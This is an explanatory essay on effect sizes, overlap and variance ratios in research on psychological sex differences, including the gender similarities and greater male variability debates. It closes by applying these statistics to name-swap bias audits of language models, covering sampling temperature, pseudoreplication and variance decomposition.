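# Group averages, overlap and variance: what the study of psychological sex differences can teach the measurement of bias in AI systems

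## What does it mean for two groups to differ on average and still overlap?

Psychologists who compare women and men usually find small differences between the two averages and a large overlap between individuals. People who test AI systems for bias also compare averages, such as the average scores a model gives to job applications from women and from men. Do the psychologists' statistics also work for AI bias, and when does an average mislead someone judging a single output? Applying these statistics to AI systems relies on an analogy between the two problems rather than an established method.

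### Mean, spread and the standardized difference

The distribution of a measurement, such as a score on a vocabulary test, describes how often each value occurs in a group. Many psychological measurements have a roughly bell-shaped distribution, with most people near the middle and few far from it. The normal curve is the idealized mathematical form of that bell. It is completely determined by its mean, or average, which marks its centre, and its standard deviation, which measures its width. About 68% of a normally distributed group lies within one standard deviation of the mean, and about 95% within two.

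The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which puts it back in the units of the test. A textbook page, W. W. Norton's *Methods Used to Study Sex/Gender Similarities and Differences*, gives two sets of five scores that have the same mean of 100 but different spreads. The scores 99, 100, 100, 100 and 101 have a variance of 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.6, while 50, 75, 100, 125 and 150 have a variance of 1,250 and a standard deviation of about 35.

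The standardized difference, d, puts mean and spread together:

d = (mean of group A − mean of group B) / standard deviation within the groups

The effect size d is the difference between two groups' means divided by their pooled standard deviation, which combines the variances of the two groups and gives the larger group more weight. Researchers on sex differences usually subtract the women's mean from the men's, so a positive d means that men scored higher on average. If two groups average 103 and 100 on a test, d is 0.2 when the standard deviation within each group is 15, and 2.0 when it is 1.5.

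Anything that widens the spread therefore shrinks d, including measurement error. The psychologist Marco Del Giudice, in *Measuring Sex Differences and Similarities*, warns that noisy measures can make differences look much smaller than they are. If half the variance in a test is noise, a true d of 0.5 will show up as about 0.35.

### What a d of 0.2 looks like

If the averages are still 103 and 100, the standard deviation is still 15, and both distributions are normal, the two curves cross at 101.5, halfway between the averages. About 46% of the higher group falls below that point, and about 46% of the lower group falls above it. Together these make up the overlap, which is about 92% of the area under each curve.

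The same d is easier to picture as a percentage. About 58% of the higher group scores above the lower group's average, compared with 50% if the averages were equal. If one person is drawn at random from each group, the person from the higher group scores higher 56% of the time. That figure is close to 50% because the gap averages only three points but varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of about 21 points. An observer who saw only a score and had to guess which group it came from would be right 54% of the time.

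When d = 2.0, the curves cross one standard deviation from each average, and the overlap falls to about 32%. About 98% of the higher group scores above the lower group's average, and a random member of the higher group outscores a random member of the lower group 92% of the time. Adult height is a familiar sex difference near this size, though many women are still taller than many men. Del Giudice cites an average d of 1.63 for height across countries, which means an overlap of about 42%. The Association for Psychological Science's *Janet Shibley Hyde Sinks Stereotypes With Data*, an account of a 2018 lecture, puts it at about 2.0.

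The formulas that Del Giudice lists give these values for normal curves of equal spread:

| d | Overlap | Overlap as share of the combined area | Higher group above the other's average | Higher group wins a random pairing | Group guessed correctly from the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 92% | 85% | 58% | 56% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 67% | 69% | 64% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 69% | 53% | 79% | 71% | 66% |
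| 2.0 | 32% | 19% | 98% | 92% | 84% |

The column for the combined area explains why some texts give the overlap at d = 0.2 as 85% and not 92%, among them the best-known paper in this field, Janet Shibley Hyde's *The Gender Similarities Hypothesis* (2005). Both figures are correct, but 92% is a share of one curve's area and 85% is a share of the area the two curves cover together. If each curve has an area of 100, they share 92 and together cover 100 + 100 − 92 = 108, and 92 out of 108 is 85%. The 85% figure comes from the statistician Jacob Cohen, whose measure U1 is the part of the combined area that the curves do not share, here 15%. Researchers still use U1; for example, *Sex Differences in Piaget's Water Level Tasks*, a meta-analysis of a test of spatial reasoning, converts its result to U1. Del Giudice prefers the share of a single curve because its meaning is easier to state, and from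 here on "overlap" means that share unless stated otherwise.

Next to the 85% figure, Hyde's paper wrongly gives 54% as the share of one group above the other's midpoint when d = 0.2. The correct share is 58%. The 54% comes from another of Cohen's measures, under which the top 54% of one group exceeds the bottom 54% of the other.

Overlap compares the distributions of scores in two groups, and it can be complete even when individuals differ a great deal. If two normal curves coincide exactly, overlap is 100%, but two people picked at random will score within half a standard deviation of each other only about 28% of the time. W. W. Norton therefore misreads the 92% overlap when it says that 92% of women and men would have similar scores.

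### The gender similarities hypothesis

Hyde claims that males and females are alike on most, but not all, psychological variables. She was arguing against popular writing that presented the sexes as different in kind. Her main example was John Gray's *Men Are from Mars, Women Are from Venus*.

Hyde's evidence was a review of 46 meta-analyses. In a meta-analysis, a researcher collects the studies on one question, computes an effect size such as d for each, and averages them, giving larger samples more weight. The researcher then checks whether the studies agree and, if they don't, looks for conditions under which the difference is larger or smaller. The 46 meta-analyses covered cognitive abilities, communication, social behaviour and personality, well-being, motor skills, and other topics, including moral reasoning. Hyde could classify 124 effect sizes from them. Ignoring direction, 30% were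 close to zero (d up to 0.10), 48% were small (0.11 to 0.35), 15% were moderate, 6% were large, and 2% (two of the 124) were greater than 1.00.

Males threw faster (d = 2.18) and farther (d = 1.98) on average, and the gap widened after puberty. Some measures of sexuality also showed large differences, notably the frequency of masturbation and attitudes to casual sex, while reported sexual satisfaction showed almost none. Men were moderately more aggressive, and the difference was clearer in physical than in verbal aggression.

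Hyde gave equal weight to how much many of the differences varied with age and situation. The male advantage in self-esteem was d = 0.16 at ages 7 to 10, rose to 0.33 in the high school years, and fell to 0.10 among adults aged 23 to 59. Boys' lead over girls in confidence with computers grew from 0.09 in grammar school to 0.66 in high school. Averaged over all studies, men helped other people more than women did (d = 0.34), but that average describes neither the studies with onlookers present (d = 0.74) nor those without them (d = −0.02, almost no difference).

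In one of the experiments Hyde cites, Lightdale and Prentice (1994) had college students play a video game in which they dropped bombs on an opponent. Half the students sat close to the experimenter, wore large name tags and answered personal questions. Among them, the men dropped 31.1 bombs on average and the women 26.8. The other half sat far away and believed that nobody was tracking them. In this group, the women dropped 41.1 and the men 36.8. Hyde reports that the sex difference disappeared when the students were anonymous, because the second gap was not statistically significant. But both gaps are 4.3 bombs, in opposite directions. The most likely reason that only the first was significant is that scores varied more among the anonymous students. The experiment does show that the setting can change the result, but it is weak evidence that the anonymous men and women behaved the same,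 because failing to detect a difference does not show that there is none.

### Later counts

The largest follow-up, by Ethan Zell and colleagues in 2015, combined 106 meta-analyses. UNC Greensboro, Zell's university, says these covered more than 12 million participants. The results were close to Hyde's. Bosak and Kulich (2022), in *Gender Similarities Hypothesis*, report that 39.4% of the effects were very small and 46.1% were small, with an average d of 0.21 regardless of whether they favored men or women. Journals' preference for publishing differences seems to have inflated the average only a little. W. W. Norton gives 0.24 for published studies alone and 0.19 for analyses that included unpublished ones.

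In some areas the estimated difference has shrunk to almost nothing in newer data. Hyde obtained the mathematics scores of more than 7 million American pupils, and the Association for Psychological Science reports an average d of 0.0065 across grades 2 to 11.

Archer (2019), in *The reality and evolutionary significance of human psychological sex differences*, found a larger average difference than Zell. He added large surveys and crime statistics to the meta-analyses and left out strength and throwing. Eagly and Revelle (2022), in *Understanding the Magnitude of Psychological Differences Between Women and Men*, compared the two sets of results. Archer's average d was 0.43, about twice Zell's. Only 40% of his effects were small or very small, and twelve exceeded 1.00, many of them involving crime and violence.

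Archer also objected to counting effect sizes at all. He argued that the same method, applied to physical features, would show that men's and women's bodies are essentially similar, since most parts are, and would miss the reproductive organs. The objection has merit because the percentages depend on what goes into the list. Eight of Hyde's effect sizes come from a single meta-analysis of whether people attribute their successes and failures to ability, effort, luck or the task, and each counts as much as the difference in physical aggression. A figure such as "78% of differences are small or close to zero" therefore partly reflects which questions psychologists have chosen to study. Archer's list also reflects choices. He searched for meta-analyses of sex differences in general, but he left out studies of how people explain success and failure, where Hyde's eight figures are all 0.16 or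 lower, and added crime statistics, where some of the largest differences lie. Eagly and Revelle conclude that the claims of similarity and of difference are both valid and organize the same data in different ways, partly because many small differences can add up when researchers combine traits.

A difference can also be consistent across studies but small. *Gender and Accuracy in Decoding Affect Cues* (2025) combined 1,188 comparisons of how well women and men read other people's emotions. Women did better in 84% of the comparisons that showed any difference. But the average d was 0.24, and at that size a random woman outscores a random man only about 57% of the time. The 84% is a share of comparisons, each averaged over many people, so it shouldn't be read as the chance that a given woman is better at this than a given man.

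Archer's own paper has a milder version of the problem. He writes that a d of 2.00 would allow 91% of people to be classified correctly as male or female. But 91% is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen member of the higher-scoring group outscores a randomly chosen member of the other group. At that d, a single score would classify 84% of people correctly.

### Small for what purpose?

The labels "small", "medium" and "large" for d values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 also come from Cohen. He offered them to researchers who had to choose a sample size and had no better estimate of the effect, and he warned that the terms were relative to the field and the method. Del Giudice calls this one of the least successful warnings in the history of statistics. He thinks what counts as small depends entirely on the subject, the variables and the goal, and he finds it "especially troubling" that Hyde treats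 differences below 0.10 as trivial. Even when d is 0.8, guessing someone's sex from their score succeeds only 66% of the time.

Hyde knew of the psychologist Robert Rosenthal's objection that modest-looking statistics can hide impressive results, which he had illustrated by converting correlations into survival rates for a cancer treatment. She answered that a d of 0.2, converted in his way, raises survival from 45% to 55%, "once again, a small effect". This is a strange example for her to choose, because ten more survivors among every hundred patients is not small to anyone who treats cancer. Her better argument is that sex differences in psychology are not a matter of life and death, and that people should interpret an effect according to how serious mistakes would be. But in arguing this she concedes her critics' main point, because the seriousness of a mistake depends on how a result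 is used, while d stays the same for every use.

Selection is the use that matters most here. Bosak and Kulich, who on the whole side with Hyde, grant that small differences in ability scores may have large effects on which students an institution admits. A simple calculation shows how. Let 10,000 people from each of two groups apply for something, let their scores differ by d = 0.2, and set the pass mark halfway between the two averages. About 5,400 of the higher group pass and about 4,600 of the lower, a gap of some 800 people. The group label remains almost useless for predicting how any one applicant will do. Both statements are true of the same two curves, and whether 0.2 is negligible depends on whether the decision concerns one applicant or the whole intake. (If the two groups are equally spread out, a stricter pass mark makes the imbalance larger in relative terms. A difference in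 spread can add to that or work against it, depending on which group varies more.)

### Scores from a language model

Applying these measures to AI requires knowing where the variation in a model's output comes from. A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, produces text in small pieces. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. This is called sampling, and it is the main reason the same question can get different answers. A setting called the temperature controls how much the draws vary. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. Suppose a model has only two possible continuations, "accept" and "reject", and the raw score of "accept" is one unit higher. The software then draws "accept" 73% of the time at a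 temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, it draws "accept" almost every time.

A name-swap audit looks for bias by giving the model the same file, such as a CV, under names that people associate with different groups, and comparing the resulting scores or decisions. Nothing else in the file changes, so a difference that persists over many trials has to come from the name. A single pair of outputs proves little, because sampling might produce different answers to the same file. With enough trials, the auditor has a distribution of scores for each group of names and can compute means, standard deviations, d and overlap as a psychologist would.

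Choosing the spread in the formula needs more care with AI systems than with people. Suppose that changing the name on a CV moves its score by three points on average. Scores for different CVs might have a standard deviation of 15, while repeated scores for the same CV have a standard deviation of 1.5. The effect of the name is then a d of 0.2 relative to the variation between CVs, but 2.0 relative to the variation between repeated runs. Readers can't interpret d unless the auditor says which spread was used.

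## Why can groups with equal averages differ at the extremes?

Two groups with the same average can have very different numbers of people at the top and bottom of a ranking if one group's scores are more spread out. *Understanding variability* (Howes and Chapman, 2024) gives the example of two imaginary antidepressants that both improve a depression score by an average of two points more than a placebo does. The standard deviation is four points for drug A and ten for drug B, so d is 0.5 for drug A and 0.2 for drug B. But if the improvements follow a normal curve, about 27% of patients on drug B gain at least eight points over placebo, compared with 7% on drug A. Drug B also leaves more patients worse off than the placebo would, 42% compared with 31%. Comparing only the averages would miss these differences, and comparing only d would favor drug A.

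### Measuring a difference in spread

The variance ratio is the variance of one group divided by the variance of the other. Researchers who study sex differences put men's variance in the numerator, so a ratio above 1 means that men vary more. Del Giudice reports that the ratio for personality and cognition is often below 1.20 and rarely above 1.50. For neuroticism and related traits, where women tend to vary more, the ratio usually lies between 0.90 and 1.00.

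Averaging variance ratios directly can mislead. If men have twice the variance of women in one study and half in another, the two results should cancel, but the average of 2.0 and 0.5 is 1.25. The natural logarithms of the two ratios are +0.69 and −0.69, which average to zero. Meta-analysts therefore average the logarithm, called lnVR, and convert the result back to a ratio. Many papers in biology and medicine use the same abbreviation for the logarithm of the ratio of standard deviations, which is half as large. For a variance ratio of 1.2, lnVR is 0.18 if it is defined by variances and 0.09 if it is defined by standard deviations.

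Spread often grows with the average. Arden and Hill (2021), in *Fundamental Errors in Kane and Mertz's Alleged Debunking of Greater Male Variability*, give worldwide average heights of 178.4 cm for men and 164.7 cm for women. The standard deviations are 7.59 cm and 7.07 cm, which makes the variance ratio 1.15. (Arden and Hill say only that it exceeds 1.07, which is the ratio of the standard deviations.) But men are also taller, and the standard deviation is 4.3% of the average in both sexes. That percentage is the coefficient of variation. The logarithm of the ratio between two groups' coefficients of variation is lnCVR:

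lnCVR = ln(SD of A / SD of B) − ln(mean of A / mean of B)

For height it is almost exactly zero, so men's heights vary about as much as their greater average height would lead one to expect.

*One dataset, four meta-analyses* recommends lnVR for questions about absolute spread and lnCVR where standard deviations tend to rise with means. The share of a group that passes a fixed mark depends on absolute spread, whatever produced it, so lnVR suits that question. A biologist who asks whether males are more variable than expected for their size needs lnCVR. Howes and Chapman add that lnCVR works only for positive values on a scale with a true zero. IQ has no true zero, and its average of 100 is arbitrary. Setting the average at 500 instead would change every coefficient of variation without any change in the people tested.

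The adjustment also misleads when spread does not follow the average. *On the treatment effect heterogeneity of antidepressants in major depression* combines trials in which patients' improvements had nearly equal standard deviations on the drug and on placebo, with a ratio of 1.01. The coefficient of variation divides each standard deviation by the group's average improvement. Because that average was larger on the drug, the ratio of the coefficients was 0.82, which makes improvements on the drug appear 18% less variable.

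Unlike these measures, the tail ratio compares the groups beyond a cutoff. It is the share of one group beyond the cutoff divided by the share of the other. Researchers need it when only the extremes count, as in a competition for a few places. Even if both groups have the same spread, a difference in averages produces a larger ratio as the cutoff moves further into the tail. Del Giudice calculates that when the averages differ by half a standard deviation (d = 0.5), the tail ratio is 1.9 for a cutoff one standard deviation above the lower group's average, 2.9 for two and 4.6 for three.

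### A variance ratio of 1.2

Suppose two normally distributed groups both average 0, but one has a variance of 1 and the other a variance of 1.2. The standard deviation of the more variable group is √1.2, or about 1.095. A cutoff at 2 is two standard deviations above the average for the less variable group, but only 2 / 1.095 = 1.83 for the other. About 2.3% of the less variable group is above that cutoff, compared with 3.4% of the more variable group, so members of the more variable group are 1.5 times as likely to be above it. At a cutoff of 3, they are 2.3 times as likely. If each group had 100,000 people, about 310 from the more variable group would be above 3, compared with about 135 from the other.

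The same excess appears at the bottom, and the less variable group is more common in the middle, even though d is zero and the overlap is about 96%. Howes and Chapman propose calling a variance ratio of 1.2 small, 2.0 medium and 2.6 large, modelled on Cohen's labels for d. Like Cohen, they warn that the labels depend on the question. For example, "small" would be a poor description of the effect of a 1.2 ratio at a cutoff of three standard deviations.

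If the averages differ as well, the tail ratio above a cutoff z is

tail ratio = Φ((g − z) / √VR) / Φ(−z)

where g is the average of the more variable group minus that of the less variable group, in standard deviations of the less variable group, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve below x. For a variance ratio of 1.2, the formula gives:

| Average of the more variable group, relative to the other | Tail ratio above 2 SD | Tail ratio above 3 SD |
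|---|---|---|
| 0.2 higher | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1 higher | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| equal | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 0.1 lower | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 0.2 lower | 1.0 | 1.3 |

If the more variable group's average is 0.2 standard deviations lower, the two groups are equally common above +2 standard deviations, but the more variable group is still more common above +3. The lower average also increases the imbalance below −2, where the more variable group becomes 2.2 times as common. The same arithmetic applies to exam marks and to the scores a language model gives job applications.

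Comparing the spread of two groups takes a lot of data. If a researcher measures 100 people in each group and finds a variance ratio of 1.2, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.8. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true ratio of 1.2, the researcher would need roughly 950 people in each group, compared with about 400 to detect a difference in averages of d = 0.2.

### The greater male variability hypothesis

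The idea that males vary more than females goes back to Charles Darwin, who noted it in many animal species. In 1894, the physician and writer Havelock Ellis applied it to people's minds as well as their bodies. According to *Variability Matters* (Wensink, Ahrenfeldt and Möller, 2020), Ellis wanted to explain why men outnumbered women both among the eminent and among people with intellectual disabilities. The statistician Karl Pearson responded with his own measurements, in which women varied more. The psychologist Edward Thorndike accepted the hypothesis and argued that schools should therefore put their resources into preparing women for occupations that needed only middling ability.

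Leta Hollingworth, another psychologist, attacked the hypothesis in the 1910s. She argued that nobody had shown men to be more variable even in anatomy, that greater variability in anatomy would not imply greater variability in mind, and that greater variability in mind would not have to be innate. Women also had little opportunity to become eminent, so a count of eminent people was a poor measure of women's range. She then gathered data to test Ellis's argument. In the records of 1,000 patients at an institution for people with intellectual disabilities, males outnumbered females, but less so at older ages. She thought this was because families expected more of boys and so noticed their difficulties sooner. She also compared the weight and length of 1,000 newborn boys and 1,000 newborn girls and found almost no difference in variability.

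The hypothesis returned to public debate in 2005, when Lawrence Summers, then president of Harvard, suggested that men's greater variability might help explain the shortage of women in science. He spoke of "many, many different human attributes", including height, criminality and mathematical ability.

### Evidence from tests, grades and preferences

*Sex differences in cognition* (Giofrè, Toffalini and colleagues, 2024) combined 75 studies of about 45,800 children who took versions of the Wechsler intelligence test. Boys varied slightly more in overall IQ (male-to-female variance ratio 1.06), visual processing (1.06) and verbal knowledge (1.08). Girls varied more in processing speed (0.95), and there was no difference in variability for short-term memory (1.01). The ratios for single subtests ranged more widely, from 1.23 for general knowledge to 0.94 for a timed task in which children copy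 symbols from a key.

These variance ratios are too small to have much effect at the extremes by themselves. With equal averages, a variance ratio of 1.06 would make boys about 1.14 times as common as girls above two standard deviations from the mean. The boys' average IQ was also higher by d = 0.10, which alone would make them 1.25 times as common there. Together, the two differences would make boys about 1.4 times as common, with the difference in averages contributing more than the difference in variance.

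In *Gender differences in individual variation in academic grades*, O'Dea, Lagisz and colleagues (2018) analysed the grades of more than 1.6 million students and found that girls' grades were higher on average and varied less than boys'. Both differences were smaller in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) than in other subjects. In simulations using these figures, the top 10% of a STEM class held equal numbers of girls and boys. Physics World's *Gender gap in science not due to exam results, says study* reports that the researchers considered the variability hypothesis disproved. Their data confirm that boys' grades vary more, but count against the claim that this explains why men dominate scientific careers, at least for careers that recruit from the top tenth of a class. The simulation is less informative about the top one in a thousand, where differences in variation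 have a larger effect.

Economic experiments have produced some of the larger ratios. Meta-analyses found ratios of 1.15 for patience, 1.25 for risk-taking and 1.30 for cooperation. *On the robustness of gender differences in economic behavior* compared how much about 260 people invested in a lottery. Males' investments varied more than females', with a ratio of 1.56, but there was no significant difference in variation when the same participants were grouped by gender instead of sex.

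### Evidence from brains and animals

*Sex Differences in the Adult Human Brain* (Ritchie, Cox and colleagues, 2018) examined brain scans of 5,216 people, 2,750 women and 2,466 men, from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Their average age was 62. The ratio of women's variance to men's averaged 0.82 across the overall volumes and the structures beneath the cortex. This corresponds to about 1.22 under the usual convention, which divides men's variance by women's. Men also varied significantly more in the volume of 64 of 68 regions of the cortex.

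Much of the greater variance in men's brain volumes may come from their larger average size. Total brain volume averaged 1,234 cubic centimetres in men and 1,116 in women, with standard deviations of 98.3 and 89.7. The variance ratio is 1.20, but the standard deviation is 8.0% of the average in both sexes. Some smaller structures still differ in relative spread. In the right hippocampus, for example, the standard deviation is 11.9% of the average in men and 11.0% in women. Ritchie and colleagues report that the differences in variance hardly changed when they adjusted for total brain volume or height. But their adjustment subtracts the volume predicted from a person's overall size and doesn't divide the remaining spread by the group's average, so the larger average could still explain much of the larger variance.

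The pattern also has exceptions. The variance of cortical thickness did not differ significantly between the sexes in 67 of the 68 regions, and women varied more in the remaining one. Women also varied more on one measure of the corticospinal tract, a bundle of nerve fibres that carries signals for movement. The same people's scores on a reasoning test showed no significant difference in variance. *Greater male than female variability in regional brain structure across the lifespan*, which covers 16,683 people aged 1 to 90, likewise found greater male variance in every measure of surface area and of volume beneath the cortex. It also found greater male variance in 60% of the thickness measures, whereas Ritchie and colleagues found it in none.

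Researchers who work with laboratory animals long assumed the opposite of Ellis's hypothesis, that the reproductive cycle makes females more variable, and many used only males for that reason. Zajitschek, Zajitschek and colleagues (2020), in *Sexual dimorphism in trait variability and its eco-evolutionary and statistical implications*, tested both ideas on 218 traits in 26,916 mice from 11 institutions. Averaged over all traits, the log ratio of the male to the female coefficient of variation (lnCVR) was 0.005, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.009 to 0.018. Neither sex was more variable overall, but the sexes differed on some types of trait. The males' coefficient of variation was about 8% higher for body structure, and the females' was about 7% higher for immune traits and 8% higher for eye traits.

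Zajitschek and colleagues chose the adjusted measure because means and variances correlated above 0.94 across traits. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because units alone can produce a high correlation. Recording a trait in milligrams instead of grams, for example, raises both its mean and its variance. The choice is still reasonable for lengths and weights, which tend to vary more among larger animals.

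*Sexist 'sexplanation' for men's brilliance debunked* (2021) reports that a meta-analysis by Lauren Harrison and colleagues found no evidence that behaviour varies more among male animals than among females.

### How a test or a sample can distort the ratio

A test that is too easy reduces the spread of recorded scores most in the group with the higher average. Suppose two groups have true averages of 100 and 103, both with a true standard deviation of 15, and take a test with a maximum score of 115. About 16% of the lower group and 21% of the higher group reach the maximum. The lower group's recorded variance is then 1.11 times the higher group's, although their true variances are equal. That ratio is larger than most of the ratios for children's IQ tests. A test that is too hard makes the group with the higher average look more variable instead.

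A scale's maximum and minimum can affect how much a group's scores vary. Girls have higher and less variable grades than boys, as would happen if many students reached the top grade. Giofrè and colleagues found that the sex with the higher average on an ability was often the more variable one. They explain this biologically, saying that highly developed traits are more vulnerable to stress, but the same pattern could arise if many children got the minimum score. A language model's ratings out of ten also have a maximum and a minimum, so they could show the same effects.

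Selection can turn a difference in spread into a difference in averages. *Uncovering sex/gender differences of arithmetic in the human brain* cites a male advantage in mathematics of d = 0.07 in general samples and 0.4 in highly selective ones. Greater male variability would produce some such increase. If two groups have equal averages and a variance ratio of 1.2, then among people more than two standard deviations above the average, the more variable group scores higher on average by a d of about 0.16. That is less than half of 0.4, so something else probably contributes, such as differences in who applies to selective programmes. Howes and Chapman describe a related problem in medical research, where unusually healthy volunteers can make a comparison group too uniform, so that patients seem more variable than they are.

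The tail ratios in the table above also assume normal curves, and Del Giudice warns that such estimates are very sensitive to departures from normality. The Laplace distribution, for example, has a sharper peak and heavier tails. With equal averages and a variance ratio of 1.2, it gives a tail ratio of 1.4 above three standard deviations, compared with 2.3 for normal curves.

Extra variance can come from one end of the distribution alone. Suppose 98% of group B has the same distribution as group A, and the other 2% averages three standard deviations lower, perhaps because of a reading disorder. Group B's variance is then 1.18 times group A's. Members of group B are 1.7 times as likely as members of group A to score below −2, but slightly *less* likely to score above +2. Baye and Monseur found a similar pattern in international school tests from 1995 to 2015. Boys' scores varied more in every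 subject, but boys were over-represented mainly at the bottom in reading and more at the top in mathematics and science. Researchers with enough data should therefore count the people in each tail directly.

### The dispute over Kane and Mertz

Kane and Mertz (2012), in *Debunking Myths about Gender and Mathematics Performance*, tested the greater male variability hypothesis by comparing mathematics scores across countries (52 of them, according to Scientific American). They reasoned that if the hypothesis were true, the male-to-female variance ratio should be above 1 in every country and similar in all of them. Among eighth-graders who took an international test in 2007, the ratio ranged from 0.91 in Tunisia to 1.31 in Taiwan. Kane and Mertz concluded that the data were inconsistent with the hypothesis.

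Arden and Hill reply that the premise is false, because men can vary more worldwide without varying more in every country. In their counterexample, two countries have equal populations, and each sex has the same average in both. Men's variance is 5 in the first country and 1 in the second, while women's is 1 and 2. The ratio of men's variance to women's is therefore 5 in the first country and 0.5 in the second, but 2 for the two countries combined. Arden and Hill also point out that Kane and Mertz's own overall figure showed 8% more variance among boys, and that tests of children are a doubtful guide to adults.

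This is a sound criticism of the claim that greater male variability is a myth. But Kane and Mertz defined the hypothesis as variability being *intrinsically* greater among males, and their data are relevant to that claim. If a country tests 2,000 boys and 2,000 girls, chance can move the variance ratio by about 9% in either direction. Sampling whole classes, as school surveys often do, makes the error larger, but the gap between Tunisia and Taiwan is still probably too wide to be chance. Something that differs between countries seems to affect the ratio, so a fixed innate difference cannot be the whole explanation. There could still be an innate contribution that local conditions enlarge or offset. Arden and Hill object that genes also differ between countries, which is true, but they do not show that those differences change the variance ratio.

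### What causes unequal spread?

Many different causes can produce the same variance ratio between two distributions. One biological proposal attributes greater male variability in mammals to the X chromosome. Females have two, so the effects of the genes on them partly average out, while males have one and show its effects in full. Consistent with this proposal, females vary more in body size in birds and butterflies, where they have the unmatched pair of sex chromosomes. Evidence for mental abilities is lacking. Giummo and Johnson found no sign of the effect in twins' cognitive scores in 2012, though they did not consider the matter closed.

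*Sex differences in number of X chromosomes and X-chromosome inactivation in females* applies the same explanation to hearing. Males varied more at 24 of 26 test frequencies across two data sets, and significantly more at 11. The paper puts the probability of getting that many significant results by chance below 0.00000002. The calculation treats the 26 results as independent, but someone who hears poorly at one frequency usually hears poorly at the next, so this probability overstates the strength of the evidence.

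Change over time supports social explanations. *Gender gaps in patience, risk-taking, trust, and prosociality* used two data sets that each represent more than 90% of the world's population. The gaps between men and women were about 20% smaller among people born in the 1980s than among those born in the 1950s, and they narrowed in variability as well as in averages. Genes change far too slowly to explain that. The result depends on separating the effect of birth year from the effect of age, since the people born later were also younger when they answered.

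The age at which a difference in variability appears is harder to interpret. Greater male variability in brain structure is already present in childhood, which suggests an early cause, but that cause could be genetic or environmental. *A 4-Year Longitudinal Study of the Sex-Creativity Relationship* found greater male variability in creativity test scores between ages 14 and 17, but not between 8 and 11. Puberty could explain the change, as could differences in how teenage boys and girls live.

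## What counts as an individual when the subject is an AI system?

In a study of sex differences, the individual is a person, and 1,000 test scores normally come from 1,000 people. In a test of an AI system, the individual could be one sampled answer, one wording of the prompt, one name, one user or one model. The choice matters because d measures the gap between two groups relative to the variation among individuals within each group, and the amount of variation is very different for answers, names and models.

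Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, distinguishes the unit of observation, the experimental unit and the unit of analysis. The unit of observation is a single answer. The experimental unit is the smallest thing the researcher samples or manipulates independently, such as a prompt or a model. The unit of analysis is the level at which the researcher draws a conclusion. Someone who reads 40 sentences in a laboratory provides 40 observations but is one participant, and Lin treats a model that answers 40 prompts in one session the same way. Counting repeated observations of one subject as separate subjects is called pseudoreplication.

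### Ten thousand answers from one model

Repeated answers from one model may be independent draws from its output distribution if every run starts a fresh conversation with the same prompt and settings, as *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains. Ten thousand such answers show very precisely how the model answers that prompt. But because they all come from the same trained network, they provide no information about how other models answer, and little about how this one would answer a different prompt.

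An invented audit shows how large the mistake can be. An auditor submits one CV to a model 10,000 times, 500 times under each of ten women's names and ten men's names. Scores for the same name have a standard deviation of 5 points. Average scores also differ between names within each group, with a standard deviation of 2 points, perhaps because some names sound older or richer. If the auditor treats the answers as 10,000 independent subjects, the standard error of the average gap between the groups (its typical chance error) is 0.11 points. The correct figure is 0.90, because the comparison is between two sets of ten names. A gap of half a point would therefore look like overwhelming evidence of bias, although chance alone could easily produce it. For this comparison, the 10,000 answers carry about as much information as 140 independent ones.

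Collecting more answers hardly helps. With 100,000 answers for the same 20 names, the standard error only falls from 0.90 to 0.89. Spreading the original 10,000 answers over 200 names cuts it to 0.30. However, if the auditor wants to know only about these 20 names, the differences between names are no longer a source of error, and the standard error is 0.10. The right number of subjects therefore depends on what the auditor wants to conclude:

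| The conclusion is about | The auditor needs many |
|---|---|
| One name on one CV | Runs |
| Women's and men's names | Names |
| Job applications in general | CVs |
| The model, however employers word the request | Prompts |
| People who chat with the model | Users and their conversations |
| Language models in general | Models |

Few audits include enough models to support the last conclusion. Lin advises researchers with fewer than five models to describe those models without generalizing to others, and says about 20 are needed for a stable estimate of the variation between models.

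### Splitting the variance

The law of total variance separates the sources of variation. For a model that scores one CV many times under several wordings of the prompt, it gives:

total variance = variance of the wordings' averages + average variance within a wording

Applying the law again separates more sources of variance. *Brittlebench* (2026) uses it to split the variance in whether models answer test questions correctly into parts due to question difficulty, changes to the prompt, and differences between runs.

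The first section's example had a name that moved a CV's score by three points, with a standard deviation of 15 between CVs and 1.5 between repeated runs. Suppose that scores also vary between wordings of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 4, and between models, with a standard deviation of 6. If the four sources are independent, their variances add up: 225 + 36 + 16 + 2.25 = 279.25. CVs then account for 81% of the variance, models for 13%, wordings for 6% and sampling for less than 1%. The same three-point gap gives five different values of d, depending on what the auditor allowed to vary:

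| What varies within each group | Standard deviation | d for a gap of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Runs only | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Runs and wordings | 4.3 | 0.70 |
| Runs, wordings and models | 7.4 | 0.41 |
| Runs and CVs | 15.1 | 0.20 |
| Runs, wordings, models and CVs | 16.7 | 0.18 |

The share of variance that comes from each source depends heavily on the task. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had seven language models score the same texts on several qualities. On average, only 34.4% of the variance reflected differences between the texts. The rest came from some models scoring higher than others overall, and from models disagreeing about particular texts. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), differences between the same model's answers to the same prompt made up 10–34% of the total variance. A researcher who runs each prompt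 only once cannot measure this variation, and will attribute it to the prompt or the model.

Differences between models don't all affect a bias audit in the same way. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners, separates models that are harsher overall from models that rank the answers differently. A harsh model lowers the scores of women and men alike and leaves the gap between them unchanged. But if an auditor pools its scores with those of a lenient model, the spread of scores grows and d falls. Models that respond differently to the names are a more serious problem, because there is no single gap to estimate.

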